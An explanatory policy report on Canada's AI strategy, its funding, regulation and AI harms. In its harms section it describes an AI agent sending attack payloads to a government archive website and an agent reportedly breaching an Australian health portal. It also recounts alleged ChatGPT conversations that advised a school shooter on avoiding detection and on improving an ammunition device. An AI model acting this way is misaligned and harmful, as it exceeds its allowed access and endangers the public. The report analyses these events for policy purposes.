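# Canadian frontier AI policy: protecting citizens and building domestic AI capacity

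## Canada's place in AI and how its policy developed

Canadian frontier AI policy is the set of laws, public spending and institutions that the federal government uses to try to protect people from harms caused by advanced AI and to secure the country a part in developing it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Almost all of these companies are foreign, most of them American, so Canadian regulators have limited reach over the developers of products Canadians use, and Canadian organisations depend on suppliers that answer to another government. The current policy is a national strategy called AI for All, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), from the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED),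 sets out the strategy. The federal budget of 5 November 2026 added to it.

### What it takes to build and run a model

Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips, called GPUs, to process very large quantities of text and other data for weeks or months. This adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The finished model also needs chips to answer each question. Compute is the hardware and time used to train and run models. The hardware sits in data centres, whose size is measured in megawatts (MW) of electrical power. Much of it belongs to the hyperscalers, a few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Sovereign compute is compute in Canada, under Canadian control and Canadian law. An American-owned data centre in Quebec is in Canada, but its owner is also subject to American law.

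Most leading developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access over the internet, so they can change the model, raise the price or end the service. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run the model. Such models attract countries worried about being cut off because no supplier can take back a downloaded copy, but this also means that nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

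Canada is a middle power with economic and diplomatic weight, but it cannot match the United States or China in AI spending. ISED cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and reports proposals for 850 megawatts of sovereign capacity by that year, about 15 percent of the need. Jeremie Harris, who heads Gladstone AI, says in BTPM's *Carney unveils 'AI for All,' a $2 billion push into AI infrastructure* (2026) that 850 megawatts is less than a fiftieth of what American private companies expect to have online in two years.

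Developing AI is different from adopting it, though public figures often blur the two. Domestic AI capacity is a country's ability to develop, run and test AI systems itself. A team in Montréal adds to Canada's capacity when it trains a model, hosts one on Canadian machines or tests one for dangerous behaviour. A hospital that buys an American chatbot has only adopted AI. Adoption can rise quickly while capacity does not grow, and buying foreign systems deepens Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers.

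### Strong research, weak ownership

Canada's reputation in AI comes from its research. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montréal did early work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current systems. Richard Sutton in Edmonton did early work on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Hinton later won a Nobel Prize, and Bengio and Sutton won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. Each city has a national AI institute: the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton.

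Foreign companies, mostly American, took much of the private capital, customers and revenue that AI produced, as BetaKit's *Is Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?* (2026) recounts. ISED counts more than 3,500 Canadian firms developing AI, but reports that nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups end up headquartered outside the country.

One Canadian company, Cohere, trains foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt to many tasks. It was founded in Toronto in 2019 and sells only to businesses and governments. ISED describes it as one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world. This is a looser use of "frontier" than the one above, because ISED says Cohere stands out for its secure handling of sensitive data, which may well win contracts but doesn't show how capable its models are. Alongside Cohere, ISED names LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in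 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design.

Canada depends more heavily on foreign suppliers further down the supply chain. Foreign companies own and control most of the data centres and cloud services that Canadians use, and factories abroad make almost all GPUs. As a result, according to ISED, foreign laws can apply to Canadian data, and a foreign government could restrict or withdraw a platform that Canadian public services run on. Canada's advantages are a cold climate, which makes cooling cheaper, and an electricity grid that draws more than 83 percent of its power from renewable and low-emission sources, but the grid has little power available for large AI sites today.

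Canadians have also been slow to use AI and wary of it. Statistics Canada found that 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. ISED puts the rate among small and medium-sized firms at 8 percent, compared with 18 percent in France and 26 percent in Germany. In a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on AI training and literacy. A 30-country Ipsos survey, reported by Global News, found that two-thirds of Canadians were nervous about AI products and 31 percent were excited about them.

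ISED concludes that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on AI adoption, but its own figures fit the claim about trust badly. Of the firms that had not adopted AI, 78 percent told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Poor literacy could explain some of those answers, but distrust explains them less well, since these firms doubt that AI is useful to them. This matters because the government presents protective rules largely as a way to win the trust that adoption needs.

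### From a research strategy to AI for All

Federal policy began in 2017 with the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026) calls the first funded national AI strategy in the world. Ottawa has since put about $742 million into it (all sums are in Canadian dollars). The strategy focused on talent. It paid for researchers and created the three institutes, but included little about who would own the resulting companies or how the law should treat their products.

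A second phase began in June 2022, when the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a general AI law aimed mainly at developers and deployers of "high-impact" systems. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, point out that its drafters worked before the recent advances in generative AI and left the detailed duties to regulations that never came. AIDA lapsed in January 2025 with the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and most unfinished bills. That left older laws on privacy, copyright and crime, and a voluntary code of conduct from 2023 for developers and managers of generative AI, which 46 organisations have now signed.

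While AIDA was stalling, federal AI funding shifted from researchers to computing infrastructure. The Budget 2024 items that ISED lists total $2.4 billion, of which $2 billion went to the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. The strategy includes up to $1 billion for public supercomputing, $700 million to attract private data centres and $300 million to subsidise Canadian firms' computing costs. The same budget gave $50 million over five years to a new Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which researches AI risks and opened in November 2024.

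In May 2025 Carney made Evan Solomon the first federal minister of artificial intelligence. Solomon told Global News that the 2017 strategy had been "vertical", focused on one research sector, but that AI now affected the whole economy at a time of geopolitical realignment. He appointed a 28-member AI Strategy Task Force and in October ran a public consultation that the government called a 30-day national sprint. The consultation received more than 11,000 submissions, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and the government released the main findings in February 2026.

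Those findings showed a deep split between members of the public, who worried about risks and called for strong regulation, and industry and scientific respondents, who were optimistic. Wendy Wong, who studies AI and human rights at the University of British Columbia, told Global News that the government's report on the findings put the economic benefits first and that citizen engagement and security felt like "secondary thoughts". The government had first promised the strategy itself for the end of 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026, and released it in June. Don Davies, interim leader of the New Democratic Party, called it rushed despite the delay and complained of little consultation. The public had been given a month to comment.

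Budget 2025 promised $925.6 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure. Earlier budgets had set aside $800 million of this, so only about $126 million was new. Canadian AI announcements often include earlier funding in their totals, and the totals for AI for All may do the same.

Within weeks of the launch, the government introduced two bills, C-34 on social media and chatbots and C-36 on consumer privacy. Budget 2026 did not revive AIDA. According to *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG's reading of the budget, it proposed $176.3 million over five years for a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission to oversee the two regimes, and announced plans to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW of sovereign compute. BetaKit's *What’s in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* reports that Ottawa will explore a Technology Stability Board to assess whether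 advanced models are safe and remain under human control. The budget put business adoption of AI at 19.2 percent, up from 6.1 percent in 2024. The strategy's target is 60 percent by 2034, which firms could reach using only foreign models.

### What AI for All contains and what it costs

The strategy has six pillars under the three principles of trust, opportunity and sovereignty. The table lists, by pillar, the ten new commitments for which ISED gave a dollar amount.

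| Pillar | Principle | New commitments with a price | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy | Trust | CAISI | 50 |
| 2. Empowering Canadians | Opportunity | Digital skills for schools (30), support for creators (50) | 80 |
| 3. Powering shared prosperity | Opportunity | Regional adoption programs (500), health mission (200) | 700 |
| 4. Building the sovereign AI foundation | Sovereignty | Two health-data projects (100 each) | 200 |
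| 5. Scaling Canadian champions | Sovereignty | Subsidised compute (700), Canadian Tech Growth Fund (500), commercialisation at the institutes (130) | 1,330 |
| 6. Building partnerships and alliances | Trust | None | 0 |
| Total | | | 2,360 |

Cost is a poor guide to the importance of some pillars. The first consists mostly of promised laws, which cost the government little. The fourth includes a public supercomputer, for which earlier budgets had already set money aside.

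The strategy's rule for infrastructure is "build-partner-buy". Canada is to build key sovereign capabilities at home "whenever possible", and to partner with trusted allies or buy what the market offers "when appropriate". The supercomputer is an example of building, and the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 to share models, infrastructure and research, is an example of partnering. Canada will continue to buy GPUs. The rule gives an order of preference but no test for the hard parts of the decision, which are choosing the key capabilities and setting how much more than the market price a domestic version may cost.

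Reports of the strategy's new money disagree, mainly because they count different things. Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy* gives "at least $2 billion" and BTPM gives $2 billion. Both figures appear to be the same list rounded down. They are easy to confuse with the $2 billion for compute from Budget 2024, which AI for All mentions but did not add. The $2.3 billion in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) matches the table and what a government spokesperson called the "new and expanded funding" in a news report on the website of FIPA, a British Columbia privacy group. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reaches $2.86 billion by including a $500 million Business Development Bank of Canada lending program, which the strategy uses but did not create.

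The $2.7 billion figure dates from after the launch. Gowling WLG, citing Budget 2026, calls it the strategy's "initial investment" but gives no breakdown. It exceeds the table's total by about $340 million. The most likely explanation is that the budget counted measures that had no price in June, such as more research chairs, free literacy training and work placements. The budget allocates $162 million to one set of placements, which would cover nearly half the gap, but the explanation is still an inference. For the commitments priced at the launch, the figure to use is $2.3 billion, which excludes the government's separately announced equity investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere.

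Much of the money will flow through existing federal programs, The Logic reported, and one of those had been slow to allocate its funds. The fund that subsidises firms' computing costs had allocated only $66 million of its original $300 million, to 44 projects, three weeks before Ottawa added $700 million to it.

### The two aims

At the launch, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Transcript*, Carney described trust as protecting people's data, privacy and children, and sovereignty as Canadians making their own choices about how AI is built, governed and used. These descriptions reflect two distinct aims, protection and domestic AI capacity. Protection means laws, institutions and technical measures meant to prevent AI from harming people in Canada or to give them redress. It can be judged by how much harm is prevented or remedied, regardless of who built the system. Domestic AI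 capacity means the ability to develop, run and test AI systems in Canada, and can be judged by what Canadians could still do if a foreign supplier withdrew. Adoption is separate from both aims, since it may make Canadians richer but may also expose more of them to faulty systems.

Protecting citizens can conflict with building domestic AI capacity because compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. To take invented figures, suppose a law required every developer to document its training data, assess its risks and pay an outside auditor, at a total cost of $2 million a year. That would be 5 percent of revenue for a company with $40 million in revenue, but 0.005 percent for one with $40 billion. A law written with foreign giants in mind would then be hardest on the Canadian firm that the government wants to keep. Legislators can soften this effect by exempting small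 developers, but that would leave those developers' products unchecked.

Testing AI models helps both to protect citizens and to build domestic capacity. An evaluator at CAISI who knows how to uncover a model's dangerous abilities can warn the government about a foreign system that Canadians already use. The same skill helps a Canadian developer find faults before a customer does, and gives a hospital or ministry grounds for choosing that developer's product. ISED also expects testing and certification against recognised standards to help Canadian firms sell abroad. Because the ability to test is itself part of domestic capacity, Canada can fund it without diverting money from either aim.

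Most spending involves a trade-off, since money that subsidises a startup's computing bill can't also pay an inspector. CAISI received $50 million of the $2.4 billion package in 2024 and $50 million of the $2.36 billion in AI for All, about 2 percent each time. The commission proposed in Budget 2026 would shift the balance somewhat, because it would receive more than three times CAISI's new funding. Its five-year cost is still about a ninth of the maximum investment in Cohere, though the government could recover money from that investment by selling its shares.

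## Identifying the harms and who can prevent them

To protect people from AI, a government has to know who can prevent each harm. That may be the developer that trains a model, the deployer (the business or public body that puts it to use), the person who misuses it, or the owner of a computer network that someone uses the model to attack. These actors are often in different countries. A Canadian law can apply to a foreign company even if Canadian authorities fail to get documents or payment from it, so the useful test of legal reach is whether a Canadian court or regulator can make the actor comply.

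Most of the harms fall into four groups. Consumer products do harm when a chatbot makes a person's crisis worse, when an image generator produces deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people), or when a company misuses personal data. Automated decisions can unfairly deny people jobs, loans or care. Criminals and hostile states can use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. The last group is severe risks from frontier models. A model could give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, or an AI system could do things nobody asked for while its operators cannot reliably stop it, which is called loss of control.

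### Deepfakes, personal data and automated decisions

Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, generated sexualised images of people without their consent, and the images spread on the social platform X. The developer could have blocked the images, the platform could have removed them, and users could have chosen not to make them. Adult victims in Canada had little power over any of the three. BetaKit reports that their recourse is largely through civil suits and varies by province. To sue, a victim must be able to identify a defendant.

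AI minister Evan Solomon said in November that he had tabled legislation to let people have deepfakes taken down and personal data deleted (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). He said it would also stop surveillance pricing, in which a company sets a customer's price using that customer's own data. A takedown right should work against a platform that does business in Canada, but it will do much less against someone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer and shares the results privately.

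Of the harms AI can cause, unfair automated decisions are the easiest for Canadian law to reach, because the deployer is usually in Canada. A Toronto bank that turns down a borrower answers to Canadian regulators even if its software came from California. Human rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whatever tool the employer uses, and Solomon points out that AI medical devices need approval before release. But unfair decisions are hard to detect. A rejected applicant sees a single refusal, may not know that software produced it, and can't compare it with thousands of others, as an auditor with access to the system's records could. Buying Canadian software would not prevent bias, since a model trained on an employer's past hiring can learn the bias in it wherever the developer is based.

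### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Mother Jones (2026), the user had been describing scenarios that involved gun violence, and OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI closed the account that month and told no one in Canada. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI defended its high threshold by saying that reporting users too readily raises privacy concerns and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

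On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. The attack also injured 27 people. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that the RCMP, Canada's national police, confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

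Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI's representatives in the last week of February. Two days later, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, set out its commitments in a letter to Solomon. OpenAI had made its criteria for calling the police more flexible, so that it could report a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

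BetaKit wrote in June that the federal government's talks with OpenAI had prompted changes inside the company but had not changed Canadian policy. The government has since introduced Bill C-34, which includes duties for chatbot providers, and British Columbia has pressed Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code. OpenAI's own policy still largely determines when the company calls the Canadian police.

OpenAI or the police have confirmed each of these facts about the accounts and the attack. What ChatGPT wrote to her, and whether it influenced her, is in dispute. Mother Jones published two more reports in the autumn, based on conversations it says she had with the chatbot. In September it reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the use of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised her on avoiding detection. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) summarises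 the November report, which added that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, and the province and survivors allege negligence.

CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs, with redactions for material such as weapon-making instructions. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* gives 8 December as the release date. The judge ruled only on secrecy and still described ChatGPT's responses as alleged. The logs should show what the chatbot wrote, but they can't establish whether the shooter would have attacked the school without it.

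Canadian authorities have had a harder time getting information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its dealings with the shooter. The commissioner's office says the company did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the material in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). An American court has now ordered the release of conversations that a Canadian regulator has been asking about for ten months. The Canadian court may still uphold the commissioner's order. Canada has some legal reach over the company, but it is slow and unproven.

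### Whether a duty to report would have helped

If Canadian law in June 2025 had required chatbot providers to report threats of violence to the police, its wording would have determined whether it covered this case. If Parliament had copied OpenAI's test of credible and imminent risk, OpenAI's reviewers could lawfully have made the same decision not to report the account. A looser test would have produced a report, as O'Leary in effect concedes when she writes that the company would refer the same account today. She also dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its rules before the attack without reviewing accounts it had already closed. In that case, a reporting duty would need to cover old cases too.

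The police would then have had the report about eight months before the attack. They could have visited the home, from which she later took two guns, according to a news article on the website of Edelson, a law firm acting for plaintiffs. Nobody knows yet whether officers would have had grounds to remove the guns, or whether a remote town could have offered her adequate treatment. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will look at the weapons, mental health services, AI's role and possible failures by the state. A report from OpenAI would have given the police a chance to intervene, and the inquest may help show how good that chance was.

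Most of the people who lost privacy would be people who were never going to hurt anyone. If reviewers flagged one in 5,000 of ten million Canadian users each year for violent content, the police would receive 2,000 reports. If two of those users were planning an attack, the other 1,998 reports would be about people who weren't, including novelists, angry teenagers and people confiding thoughts they would never act on. These numbers are invented, and O'Leary's letter contains no real ones, although she promised transparency about reports to the police. Some users would stop confiding in chatbots, and others would switch to open-weight models on their own machines, where no company reviews their conversations. A stricter test for reporting would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing an attacker.

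On this evidence, a narrow duty to report seems defensible once a human reviewer has found signs of real intent. Providers would have to publish how many reports they made each year and how many the police judged serious, so that Parliament could use those figures to adjust the threshold. But if Mother Jones is right about the conversations, not reporting her was only part of OpenAI's failure. A chatbot that refused to help with weapons would have lowered the danger without sending anyone's conversations to the police, and only OpenAI could have built that refusal into ChatGPT.

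### The attack on federal systems

On 30 November 2026 the federal government disclosed that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks. The one confirmed data breach was at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* explains that the ministry's NEXCOL system handles import and export permits for controlled goods, including firearms and other military goods. The ministry learned of the breach on 25 November and restored the system on 28 November, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). On 1 December the minister, Anita Anand, said that the breach had affected about 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents.

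Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents* notes that Anand's update left out what the documents contained, whether the attackers had copied them, who the attackers were and how they got in. Cybernews' *Hackers use AI to steal 125K sensitive files from Canadian government* describes the files as stolen, which goes further than the figures she gave. It also reports Defence Minister David McGuinty's statement that numerous ministries had taken websites down, which doesn't mean that all of them lost data. By 3 December the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal cyber defence agency, had found no compromised data outside Global Affairs, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal cyber agency says export system breach contained to one department* (2026). A military recruitment portal had gone offline after suspicious activity, but the agency found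 no breach there.

Officials suspect that AI was used in the attack but have not confirmed it so far. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) says the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. Anand used the same hedge, and neither statement included technical evidence. The National Law Review's headline, *Canada Confirms Attacks Using Agentic AI Agents*, is therefore too strong. The suspicion is plausible, because the Cyber Centre had already warned that attackers were using such tools more often. Bell Canada had also blamed an "agentic threat actor" for a breach it confirmed on 17 November, according to National Herald's *Cyber breach affects 125,000 documents on Canada’s export permit system*. But Bell, like the government, was describing an attack on itself, and the two attacks were different.

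This uncertainty matters less for preventing attacks than for assigning blame. According to the Treasury Board statement, many of the weaknesses that attackers exploit are already well known, and AI helps attackers find and use them faster, leaving less time to respond. Systems therefore need to be patched and intruders detected sooner, which is the federal government's responsibility on its own networks. In October 2025, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Gaps exist in the federal government's approach* (2025) had found important gaps in the government's cyber defence services, its monitoring and its response during active attacks. Government policy required only 85 of 204 federal organisations to use the central IT agency's internet service, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts*. The auditor's concern about that gap was with small agencies,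 so it may be unrelated to the breach at Global Affairs. Slow detection and response could be relevant, but Ottawa has not published enough to tell.

Three days after disclosing the activity, the government gave CAISI $2 million for research on cyber defence. Global News (2026) reported that Solomon did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the agencies that defend federal networks also needed more money. The research may help later, but it does not fix existing vulnerabilities in servers.

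### AI agents that nobody told to attack

The suspected attackers in November were people using AI as a tool, but an earlier incident may have involved no human attacker. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, sent 899 search requests to the Library and Archives Canada website, looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen requests contained attack payloads, which are inputs written to find or exploit a flaw in the site, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). The attempts failed, and the Cyber Centre found no indication that anyone had breached government systems.

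Transluce, a research lab in San Francisco, uncovered the episode and told Ottawa in late September, nearly four months after the first attempt. It said the episode resembled earlier activity it had linked to OpenAI, but did not confidently attribute this one to the company. OpenAI acknowledged only that its models had tried to reach public information on Canadian government sites, according to Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*. The article also reports that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal and accessed files.

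The developer is best placed to prevent this kind of harm, because it trains the agent, limits what the agent may do and can read its activity logs. Canadian criminal law fits the case poorly, because the offence of unauthorised computer use requires a person who acted dishonestly, and perhaps no person intended the thirteen requests. A well-defended website blocks crude attempts like these, but more capable agents will make attempts that are harder to block. If foreign developers give it access, Canada can test their models for such behaviour and share what it finds. It has also joined Germany in investing $150 million in Yoshua Bengio's effort to build AI that cannot "go rogue", Jäger reports. Even if Bengio succeeds, his methods will protect Canadians from foreign agents only if the foreign companies adopt them.

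### Comparing the harms

The table rates each harm on whether Canadian authorities can compel the actor best placed to prevent it, and on whether more domestic AI capacity would help. It treats owning a Canadian model separately from having the skill to test models and defend networks, because one can help with a harm when the other does not. A Canadian chatbot as good as ChatGPT would have made no difference in Tumbler Ridge unless the shooter had used it, and Cohere, Canada's main model developer, does not sell to consumers. A domestic model would help far more if a foreign supplier cut Canada off, but that harm belongs with the question of access. Domestic law is strongest where the deployer or network owner is in Canada, and weakest against anonymous attackers and the training decisions of foreign developers.

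| Harm | Who could prevent it | Where they are | Canadian legal reach | Would domestic capacity help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assists or encourages violence | Developer; police, if warned | United States; Canada | Partial: OpenAI is contesting a provincial order | Owning a model: little. Testing: some, if the developer fixes the faults |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Developer, platform, the person who makes them | Often the United States; anywhere | Partial: civil suits now, takedown rights in tabled legislation | Owning a model: almost none. Detection tools: some |
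| Surveillance pricing | Seller | Mostly Canada | Good, if Parliament passes the tabled legislation | Little: a Canadian seller can misuse data held in Canada |
| Unfair decisions on jobs, loans or care | Deployer | Mostly Canada | Good, but victims may not know that software was involved | Owning a model: little. Auditing skill: a lot |
| AI-enabled attack on federal networks | Network owner; attacker | Canada; unknown | Full over federal bodies; almost none over an unidentified attacker | Owning a model: little. Skilled defenders: a lot |
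| Foreign AI agent acts outside its instructions | Developer; owner of the targeted site | Mostly the United States; Canada | Weak over the developer; good over the site's owner | Owning a model: almost none. Testing: early warning |
| Foreign model helps someone make a biological weapon | Developer, before release | Mostly the United States and China | Weak, and nobody can recall an open-weight model | Owning a model: almost none. Testing: early warning |

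## Testing whether regulation slows or supports Canadian AI

When a government finds a harm that its laws can address, it still has to ask how a rule against that harm would affect the Canadian AI industry. Some expect regulation to drive companies and capital out of the country, while others expect it to win over the customers those companies need. Both sides cite surveys and studies, but most of these measure something narrower than either side claims.

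### The case that regulation slows AI

The most common objection to regulation is that compliance costs weigh most on small companies. The Montreal Economic Institute (MEI), a free-market think tank, makes this objection to the AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, which sets heavier duties for riskier uses. MEI (2026) argues that the Act may hold back innovation without guaranteeing better protection. In Canada, 85 percent of technology firms have fewer than ten employees and lack a compliance team, according to *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, an essay from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI).

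The essay also argues that companies accept European rules to sell to 450 million Europeans, but Canada's market is too small to give Ottawa the same leverage. A distinct Canadian law would therefore add to the foreign rules that Canadian exporters already follow. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, also warned Ottawa against compliance requirements that depart from international norms. During the hearings on AIDA, a witness from a large technology company told MPs that such companies could meet AIDA's "incredibly high" compliance costs but that the Canadian AI industry would suffer (openparliament.ca). Large companies had their own reasons to oppose AIDA, but the admission that they could afford to comply fits MEI's argument.

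Founders who dislike Canadian conditions can easily leave. Alhamad writes in *Bridging the AI Policy Gap* that many Canadian AI founders incorporate in Delaware. He cites a study of three leading Canadian universities in which one in four science and engineering graduates had gone to work abroad, as had 66 percent of the software engineers among them. In January 2026 Y Combinator, an American startup investor, said it would stop funding companies incorporated in Canada, but it quickly backtracked. If leaving is this easy, even a modest new regulatory burden could lead a founder to go.

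Legal uncertainty may also deter capital, because an investor who can't tell which rules a product will face has to allow for the worst case. AIDA created this problem for the two and a half years it was before Parliament. The Business Council of Canada, which represents the leaders of the country's largest companies, reports that its members rank the regulatory burden as the biggest influence on their investment decisions, above even trade relations with the United States. That ranking covers regulation of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI rules in particular. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Canada’s AI strategy needs to avoid excessive precaution* raises the same concern about AI, warning regulators against trying to prevent everything that could go wrong. Solomon similarly said in his first speech as AI minister, in June 2025, that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings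 and regulation".

### The case that regulation supports AI

A year later, ISED made the opposite case in Solomon's own strategy, writing that people and institutions will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous and that trust is "not a brake on innovation". This is plausible when buyers can't judge a product's quality, because they may buy nothing or choose the most famous company. Independent test results are most useful to a small Canadian firm with no reputation, so a testing requirement could bring it customers as well as costs.

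Supporters of regulation also use the argument about uncertainty, since investors can learn from a finished law what a product must do. When KPMG (2025) surveyed 750 Canadian business leaders, 92 percent wanted a federal framework for AI as soon as possible. In *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, Naglie calls for a modern federal baseline on privacy and AI, with common documents that let a firm prove its compliance once and reuse the proof elsewhere, because he considers the Canadian market too small to split up. The C.D. Howe Institute published both this case for federal rules and the warning about precaution.

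*Tech lobby group says Ottawa's AI regulation needs to come faster* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for growing companies, wanted Ottawa to regulate AI sooner, while leaving companies freer to release less risky products and test new ones. Laurent Carbonneau, the council's policy director at the time, told MPs that it represented 150 technology companies headquartered in Canada, with more than 52,000 employees in the country.

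In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio urged MPs to put an AI law in place quickly, even an imperfect one, because he thought very capable systems might arrive before governments were ready. Delay could also hurt the industry if a disaster leads Parliament to legislate in anger, though this argument has the least evidence of those for regulation. The government introduced Bill C-34 four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which offers some support. But Ottawa had already introduced an online harms bill in 2024, so the shooting can't explain all of C-34, and nobody can show that an earlier law would have been milder.

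### What executives and founders say

The other answers in KPMG's survey make its 92 percent result less decisive. The same share of respondents wanted regulation to be relatively light, and 91 percent wanted governments to cut red tape. A person can hold all three views. However, between 87 and 94 percent of respondents agreed with each statement for which KPMG published a result, including one that a $2.5 billion federal pledge for digital infrastructure was too small. When people agree with nearly everything put to them, their agreement with any one statement is weak evidence of how much they would give up for it.

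The sample also leaves out almost all small companies, which are at the centre of the dispute. About 84 percent of KPMG's respondents worked for companies with annual revenue of at least $300 million, and nearly all the rest worked for companies above $50 million. The Business Council also represents large companies, so most of the polling on both sides comes from them.

Alhamad, a founder himself, offers more direct evidence on why companies leave. He blames the supply of capital, the lack of a Canadian-controlled cloud service fit for business use, and the federal government's reluctance to buy from startups. He doesn't list AI regulation. The closest he comes is a complaint about the complexity of public procurement, which involves the government's rules for its own purchases. His list came from one afternoon's discussion among people who build AI, so it can't show how common each reason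 is.

The timing is better evidence, because founders and graduates were leaving while Canada had no general AI law, so such a law cannot have driven them out. The prospect of AIDA may have discouraged some from staying before the bill lapsed in January 2025, but Y Combinator's announcement came a year later. Regulation could still make the outflow worse, but removing it would not address the causes that Alhamad lists.

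### Whether distrust holds back use

ISED bases its case for trust on Canada's rank of 42nd out of 47 countries in a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people through online panels, including 1,025 in Canada, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. A KPMG summary (2025) ranks Canada 25th on trust among the 30 advanced economies surveyed. Together, the two ranks imply that all 17 emerging economies placed above Canada.

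Canada's rank of 42nd, sixth from the bottom, partly reflects the inclusion of emerging economies, where 57 percent of people reported trusting AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a figure of 34 percent for Canada, about five points below the average for advanced economies. That gap is real but less alarming than the rank suggests.

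A survey of individuals can show how people feel about AI and whether those who trust it use it more, but not why a company hasn't bought any, or whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. The Canadian results suggest that people can use AI without trusting it. In Canada, 61 percent of workers said they intentionally used AI at work, while 34 percent of respondents were willing to trust it. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the same countries in 2022, and in those countries trust fell while adoption rose. ISED ranks Canada 15th in the world for use of AI by individuals, at 37 percent, based on a different comparison.

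Three-quarters of Canadian respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, but 92 percent knew of no law or policy that applied to AI in Canada, although privacy and human rights law already covered many uses. A new statute will reassure few people if they never hear of it, so building trust through legislation depends on publicity and visible enforcement as much as on what the law says.

The evidence is stronger for ISED's claim that low AI literacy also holds back adoption. Gillespie and colleagues found that AI literacy was the strongest predictor of whether employees used AI at work and whether they checked its output. Some of that link must come from people learning by using the tools. Even so, the case for paying for training is stronger than the case, based on trust rankings, that a law would raise adoption.

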